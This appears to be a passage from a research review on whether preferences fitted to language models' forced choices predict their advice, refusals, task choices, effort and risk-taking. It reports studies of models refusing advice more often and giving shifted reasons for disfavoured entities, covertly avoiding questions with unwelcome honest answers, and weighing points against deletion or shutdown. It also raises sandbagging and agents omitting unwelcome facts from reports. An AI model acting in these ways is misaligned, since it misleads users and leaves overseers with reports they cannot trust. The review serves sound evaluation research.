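Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model expresses indifference when it answers "A" in both orders of the options. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Treating these answers as a 50–50 split made the fitted scores predict other choices much better, which is a good reason to average over the two orders. But averaging would also give a 50–50 split if the model had a gap, so the better fit isn't evidence for indifference over a gap.

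Researchers also measure different things under the name of completeness. Mazeika and colleagues use the average confidence of a model's choices, with both orders combined. Buchanan and Foster use the probability that the model answers with one of the options on offer and not with some other word. Neither matches the standard definition, which allows indifference but not gaps:

| How the model handles a pair | Complete by the standard definition? | Confidence | Probability of a valid answer |
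|---|---|---|---|
| Is indifferent and picks at random | Yes | Low | High |
| Has a gap and picks at random | No | Low | High |
| Has a gap and always picks the shorter description | No | High | High |

A rise in confidence therefore doesn't show that a model can rank more pairs of options. The model may have learned a firmer rule for choosing between options it still can't rank.

The small-improvement test, which is closely related to strong stochastic transitivity, can separate the cases. Suppose a model picks a direct flight over a one-stop flight half the time, and picks the direct flight with free breakfast over the same flight without it 99 per cent of the time. If each flight has one score and the noise is equal, the model should pick the direct flight with breakfast over the one-stop flight at least 99 per cent of the time. If it does so only half the time, it violates strong stochastic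 transitivity by 49 percentage points, as an agent with a gap would.

Some of the violations that Chawla and colleagues attribute to several orderings could therefore be preferential gaps. The office manager who weighted two utilities slightly differently each time is an intermediate case, and the manager's choices also violate the strong condition.

Ajayi and colleagues' ladders are well suited to looking for gaps. A researcher could take the comparisons in which the original outcome wins about half the time and check whether the win rate stays near half as the outcome improves. A long stretch near 50 per cent would suggest a gap, as long as it appears in each presentation order separately. If the model always answers "A", the win rate will be 100 per cent in one order and zero in the other.

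### What a sound test should include

Thorough testing is affordable. Ajayi and colleagues asked each model configuration about 420,000 questions in their main experiment, and the whole study cost around $2,750. A test that could settle more of these disagreements would need:

- **A fixed list of outcomes with hard comparisons in it.** Researchers should decide in advance which descriptions count as the same outcome, and report cycles among closely matched options separately.
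- **Separate results for each order and wording.** If a ranking appears only after averaging, readers need to know which kind of averaging produced it.
- **A simulated chooser for comparison.** Researchers can program a chooser with the fitted utilities and the fitted noise, and give it the same number of trials. If it also fails the ladder test on 40 per cent of curves, a language model that fails on 40 per cent has shown no inconsistency.
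- **Rival explanations.** These include unequal noise, several orderings, a set of utility functions, and a plain preference for one position. Each should predict choices about outcomes that played no part in the fit, as well as new pairs of familiar ones.
- **Lotteries.** These should include pairs like the Allais choices.
- **A way to decline.** The model should be able to answer that two options are equally good or that it can't compare them, and small improvements should then check which of these its choices support.
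- **Repeats under different conditions.** The same model should answer with and without reasoning, and after unrelated work or an emotional prompt. A single session can show that a utility function fits the model's choices, but not that the function is fixed.

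## Testing whether fitted preferences predict a language model's behaviour

A utility function fitted to a language model's forced choices can predict its next forced choice very well. But a company using the model as a booking agent needs to know things such as which flights it will recommend, how much risk it will take with a tight connection, and whether it will search less carefully for a one-stop flight because it prefers direct ones. The forced choices don't settle any of this, because in each one the model only replied "A" or "B", the conversation ended, and neither outcome happened.

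Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they would choose, from revealed preferences, which are shown by choices people have to carry out. The two often differ in people, so they may also differ in language models. The easiest place to look for a difference is in the advice a model gives, because giving advice takes hardly more effort than making a forced choice. Carrying out a chosen task takes more effort, and doing a task especially well takes even more.

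### Advice and refusals

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute measured five leading models' preferences among 72 entities that a person might donate to (*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, 2026). They asked each model about all 2,556 pairs and ranked the entities by its answers. Then, in separate conversations, they asked which of two entities a user should donate to. The ranking implied by each model's advice almost matched its preference ranking, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 of the entities, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

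Asking "Which should I donate to?" is only a small step beyond the forced choices, because it is similar to asking "Which do you prefer?" A model could also answer both questions from what it has learned about each entity's work. To reduce refusals, the prompt told the models that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to go by their own preferences.

The refusals are more informative, because the models were not asked to express preferences by refusing. Slama and colleagues removed the measures that discouraged refusals and repeated each question until they got a valid answer, up to 100 times. All five models needed more attempts for the entities they liked less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. In three models, the reasons given for refusing also changed. When these models refused to advise on an entity from their favourite quarter, they nearly always said that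 the decision was personal. For the least favoured quarter, they gave that reason only 51 to 61 per cent of the time, and often said instead that they had to stay neutral. A user who sees one such refusal cannot tell that the model refuses less often for other entities.

### What models say they want and what they decide

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) compares four models' descriptions of their own goals with their decisions. The researchers gave the models medical cases and had them choose between diagnosing an illness, ruling it out and deferring the decision. In separate conversations, they asked the models to estimate the probability of illness in each case, and to state how bad they considered a missed illness and a deferral compared with a false alarm. They also estimated the same relative weights from the decisions, using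 a random utility model.

Suppose a model's stated losses are 10 for a missed illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a deferral. For a patient with a 10 per cent chance of being ill, the expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1 for ruling out the illness, 0.9 for diagnosing it and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. If it rules out the illness instead, it is acting as if a missed illness were less than five times as bad as a false alarm. The models in the study tended to exaggerate in this direction when they described their own losses.

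The table shows how often each model's decision was the best one under its stated costs and under the fitted costs. For the last column, Yamin and colleagues added the model's own earlier estimate of the probability to the prompt and fitted the costs again.

| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with the estimate in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
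| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because they come from the same decisions they have to match, but it is probably small, since the fit can adjust only two ratios. Some of the models also deferred nearly every time in some kinds of case, which makes those decisions easy to match. Still, for three of the four models the gap is too wide for these effects to explain much of it, so asking a model what it is trying to achieve is a poor way to predict what it will decide.

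The last column is also evidence against a fixed function. Reminding a consistent agent of its own estimate shouldn't change its decisions, but these models became more decisive, as if deferring had become more costly. The costs fitted under one prompt therefore didn't carry over to the other. Yamin and colleagues had the same problem when they used the fitted costs to forecast the effect of new instructions. Their forecasts correlated moderately with the actual improvement (0.56) when the instruction specified which costs to use. When the prompt supplied the true probabilities, the correlation was slightly negative, because that information changed the models' apparent costs as well as their beliefs.

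A game is an even simpler test of how a model trades one thing against another. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) told eight models to pick 1, 2 or 3, earn that many points, and get as many points as they could. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also had a consequence for the model, such as deletion, shutdown or more human oversight, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In a sixth, picking 2 earned the model free time. A model that weighs points against deletion should pick 3 when the threat is slight and stop at some higher intensity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this, switching from 3 to 2 once the deletion threat reached about the middle of the scale.

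Mikaelson and colleagues found such coherent trade-offs in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence. They classed 17 as weak and 26 as showing no trade-off, and concluded that current models lack unified preferences. These counts don't fully support that conclusion. A model that maximises points, as the prompt told it to, will pick 3 every time. Its choices fit a utility function perfectly, yet Mikaelson and colleagues class them as "no trade-off". The "weak" label is also odd, because in at least eight of those 17 cases, including GPT-4o's response to deletion, the share of the model's main choice varied by more than 80 percentage points across the scale, but not steadily enough to qualify as coherent. As with Ajayi and colleagues' ladders, a strict test of shape rejects many curves that mostly move in the right direction.

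*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests more directly whether preferences fitted to a model's answers to questions predict its behaviour in games. It uses each model's fitted preferences to predict the result of the final round of several games. No later moves depend on that round, so planning ahead can't explain a failed prediction. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. The size of their errors about the partner's payoff and the environment depended on the game and the model.

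### Carrying out the chosen task

All the choices so far were on paper, since no patient received a diagnosis and no model faced deletion. In August 2026, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, reported experiments in which 20 models had to do what they chose. Each model named its choice on the first line of its reply and then started work. There were three designs:

- **Short or long.** The model chose between two lengths of the same task, one twice as long as the other, such as 80 or 160 items. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms).
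- **Which question.** The model chose which of two questions to answer. Most came from the website Quora. The researchers constructed 20 others, which they called leisure questions, to match what models write when they are free to write anything.
- **Which job.** The model chose between two work assignments from GDPval, a collection of realistic tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers cut the work short to save money, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

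Models picked the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, even when both tasks required the same amount of writing. This aversion to tedium was stronger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and a less certain 0.58 among the nine that don't. A general tendency to write less can't explain the difference between the two kinds of task, but a tendency to avoid mistakes might. The tedious tasks all have right answers, so a longer list creates more chances for error, whereas creative work such as a metaphor can't be marked wrong in the same way.

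The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. This feature lowered a question's rating by 310 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. By the Elo formula, the models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, since the model avoids the subject instead of flattering the user. In ordinary use, though, a chatbot gets one question and has to respond to it, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same model would answer less honestly in that situation.

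Leisure questions were the favourite category for nearly every model. When Wang and colleagues let the models write about anything, 336 of the 400 essays were contemplative, on subjects such as memory and silence. The models' free writing therefore predicted their choices between two options, which is good evidence that the preference isn't just a product of the forced-choice format.

More capable models also had fewer cycles in their choices between questions (a correlation of −0.67). This agrees with the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found in stated preferences, but position bias accounts for part of the correlation. A model that usually picks the first option will produce cycles whatever its preferences between the questions. Excluding the six models with the strongest bias weakened the correlation to −0.60. For jobs, a similar exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could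 easily be due to chance.

### Working harder for a preferred outcome

A model's choices may not predict how well it performs, just as a worker might always volunteer for the same jobs and still do every job equally carefully. Slama and colleagues tested whether preferences affect performance by telling the models that a user was in a competition and would donate the winnings to a named entity. The models then answered 9,427 yes-or-no questions about short passages, with each of the 72 entities in turn as the beneficiary.

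Two models were more accurate when the money went to entities they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. The differences were tiny. One model's accuracy was 88.9 per cent for its least preferred entities and 89.5 per cent for its most preferred.

On longer tasks that required tools, such as web research and hacking challenges, none of the five models did significantly better for its five favourite entities than for its five least favourite. But this test could have detected only a fairly large effect. For the hacking challenges, each group of five entities had 400 runs per model, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of two or three percentage points, several times the gap on the reading questions. Slama and colleagues also say they didn't directly measure sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

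Tasks with right answers may also leave little room for extra effort. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) instead used writing tasks, which a model can nearly always do a little better. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes such as saving people of various countries, saving animals, or adopting a policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

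Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. For each comparison the model wrote two texts, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without knowing what either prompt had promised. Zhou and Ackerman used the same procedure to compare other pairs of prompts:

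| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first prompt's text won |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranks high | Promises an outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make its best effort | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises nothing | 40.5% |

The 51.2 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so it is consistent only with a small effect or none. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from the preferred outcome. A wider gap in utility between the two outcomes didn't produce one, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. Writing done with the prospect of saving 1,000 people was no better than writing for a competition with no stated outcome.

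### Is a promised outcome a fair test?

The models may not have believed the promise. A commenter on Ackerman's post about the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires*, suggested that a model could probably tell the scenario was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes presented in the same kind of prompt did affect the writing. He added that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning and much more often took the scenario at face value.

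The second point is better because a model can react to a harmful outcome without believing it is real. Developers train models to avoid requests that mention things like bioweapons, and that training could make an essay worse whether or not the sponsor exists. Written reasoning is closer to direct evidence of belief, although models don't always write down what influences them.

Most of the low-ranked outcomes were still good ones, such as saving fewer people or a less favoured animal. An agent that valued these outcomes at all, and didn't mind making an effort, would write its best text for both prompts, and the judges would split evenly. So the 51.2 per cent result doesn't by itself show that the utilities have no effect on behaviour. The comparison with the request for effort is more informative. That request improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could have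 written better text before, but neither the high-ranked nor the low-ranked outcomes had been enough to make them do so.

Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful outcomes because developers train models to avoid them. They didn't measure the utilities of these outcomes, but the models would presumably have ranked most of them near the bottom. Ackerman's post also mentions one significant result at the widest gaps in utility, which came entirely from policies and seemed to be due to worse writing for the policies that the models liked least. Fitted utilities might therefore predict when a model will do worse work for something it strongly dislikes, even if they don't predict when it will do better work for something it likes.

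A fairer test would use stakes that the model can see. Wang and colleagues' design does this, because the model gets its chosen task immediately and doesn't depend on a sponsor keeping a promise. Researchers could combine the two studies by letting the quality of one text determine the next assignment. For example, the model could get a question about memory or silence after a good essay, and 160 Roman numerals after a poor one. After a few rounds, the conversation would contain evidence that the consequences were real. It would also help to run Zhou and Ackerman's competition with people, since we don't know how much better a professional translator works when the client supports a favourite charity.

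### Certainty equivalents

Risk is a good subject for testing prediction, because a single number from a simple gamble should help predict many other decisions. The usual number is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent considers as good as the gamble. For example, a gamble that pays 20 tokens or nothing with equal chances pays 10 on average. An agent whose utility equals its number of tokens has a certainty equivalent of 10 and is called risk-neutral. If its utility is the square root of that number, the gamble has an expected utility of √20 / 2, or about 2.24. A sure 5 tokens has the same utility, so the certainty equivalent is 5 and the agent is risk-averse.

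In November 2026 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published a benchmark based on this idea. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, had models choose between that gamble and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. OpenAI's full-size models moved towards risk neutrality over time. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure is as close to risk-neutral as the test allows, because a model that gambles at 9 tokens and takes the sure amount at 10 scores about 9.5.

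The newer models' answers also varied less. For four recent models, the benchmark measured how far the certainty equivalent moved, in tokens, when something irrelevant changed:

| Change | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same prompt | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Rewording it | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Adding irrelevant facts | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
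| Swapping the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Showing sure amounts together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changing the answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

Larger numbers mean less stable answers. The benchmark's text reverses this at one point and describes Claude Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" than the others, when it was the least stable of the four.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the other models are stable because they calculate expected value, which doesn't depend on how the question is worded. Older models usually calculated it too, but often chose based on the details of the scenario instead. When GPT-4o chose the option with the higher expected value, it ignored the scenario altogether in 35 per cent of its replies, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-5.6.

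This makes the newer models easier to predict, but those predictions may not be about what the models want. In one scenario, an AI system could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of 80 or 10, which averages 45. Opus 5 took the 14 and wrote that it didn't value independence for its own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, offered a sure 34, compared it with 45 and gambled. They treated the number in the prompt as the thing to maximise, so their choices may reflect the prompt more than anything they want. Opus 5's choice maximises expected utility for an agent that sees no benefit in more autonomy, so an agent can refuse the higher average every time and still have a utility function. But Opus 5's sensitivity to wording suggests that any utility function it has isn't fixed.

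The same caution applies to what the benchmark calls inconsistency. As the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million, the share of a gamble's average payout that Opus 5 gave up for certainty rose from about 5 per cent to about 15 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's share rose from zero to about 8 per cent. One fixed utility function for money can produce this pattern if it curves more sharply at large sums. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 for its own tokens and 7.76 for a person's, which is also consistent if tokens for different recipients count as different outcomes. But someone who tested these models only with small sums, or only with their own tokens, would badly predict their choices with large sums or with a person's tokens.

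A prediction can also fail because the model refuses to choose, and a utility function over the two options does not predict when it will refuse. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many of the questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their analysis. In the scenario about autonomy, it refused 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent of the time when the sure option came first.

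In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (July 2026), Sun, Min and colleagues tested attitudes to risk without stating the odds. Six models and 100 people steered a drone past obstacles, triaged patients and invested money. At each step they first rated how dangerous the situation was, then chose how boldly to act. The ratings help separate a model that underestimates danger from one that recognises it and acts boldly anyway. Without stated odds, the models also had no simple gamble whose expected value they could calculate, so consistent answers are harder to attribute to arithmetic.

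Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. Excluding Grok 4 after seeing the results makes the agreement look stronger than it is, but if the orders were random, the chance of any five of the six agreeing this well would be less than 1 in 2,000. However, the order only predicts which of two models will be more careful with patients, not how careful either will be, and Sun and colleagues found that how sharply a model reacted to rising danger depended on the task.

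### Where the predictions hold

So far, fitted preferences best predict later choices between similar options. They predict new forced choices and donation advice closely, and refusals to give that advice fairly well. Costs fitted to a model's diagnoses describe those diagnoses better than the model's own account does, as long as the prompt stays the same. Attitudes to risk carry over between settings for some models, most reliably for those that just compute the average. Nobody has shown that a model works noticeably better for outcomes it prefers, and there is too little evidence on long tasks with tools to say much either way.

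A fitted preference for direct flights is therefore a reason to expect the booking agent to recommend them, and perhaps to refuse more often when someone asks about one-stop flights. It doesn't yet justify expecting the agent to search carelessly once the traveller has asked for a one-stop flight. But an agent that works alone for hours makes many small choices, such as which airline to check first, which tedious step to shorten and which unwelcome fact to leave out of its report. These are more like the choices in Wang and colleagues' experiments than like writing a better essay, so preferences could affect the result even if the agent never tries less hard.
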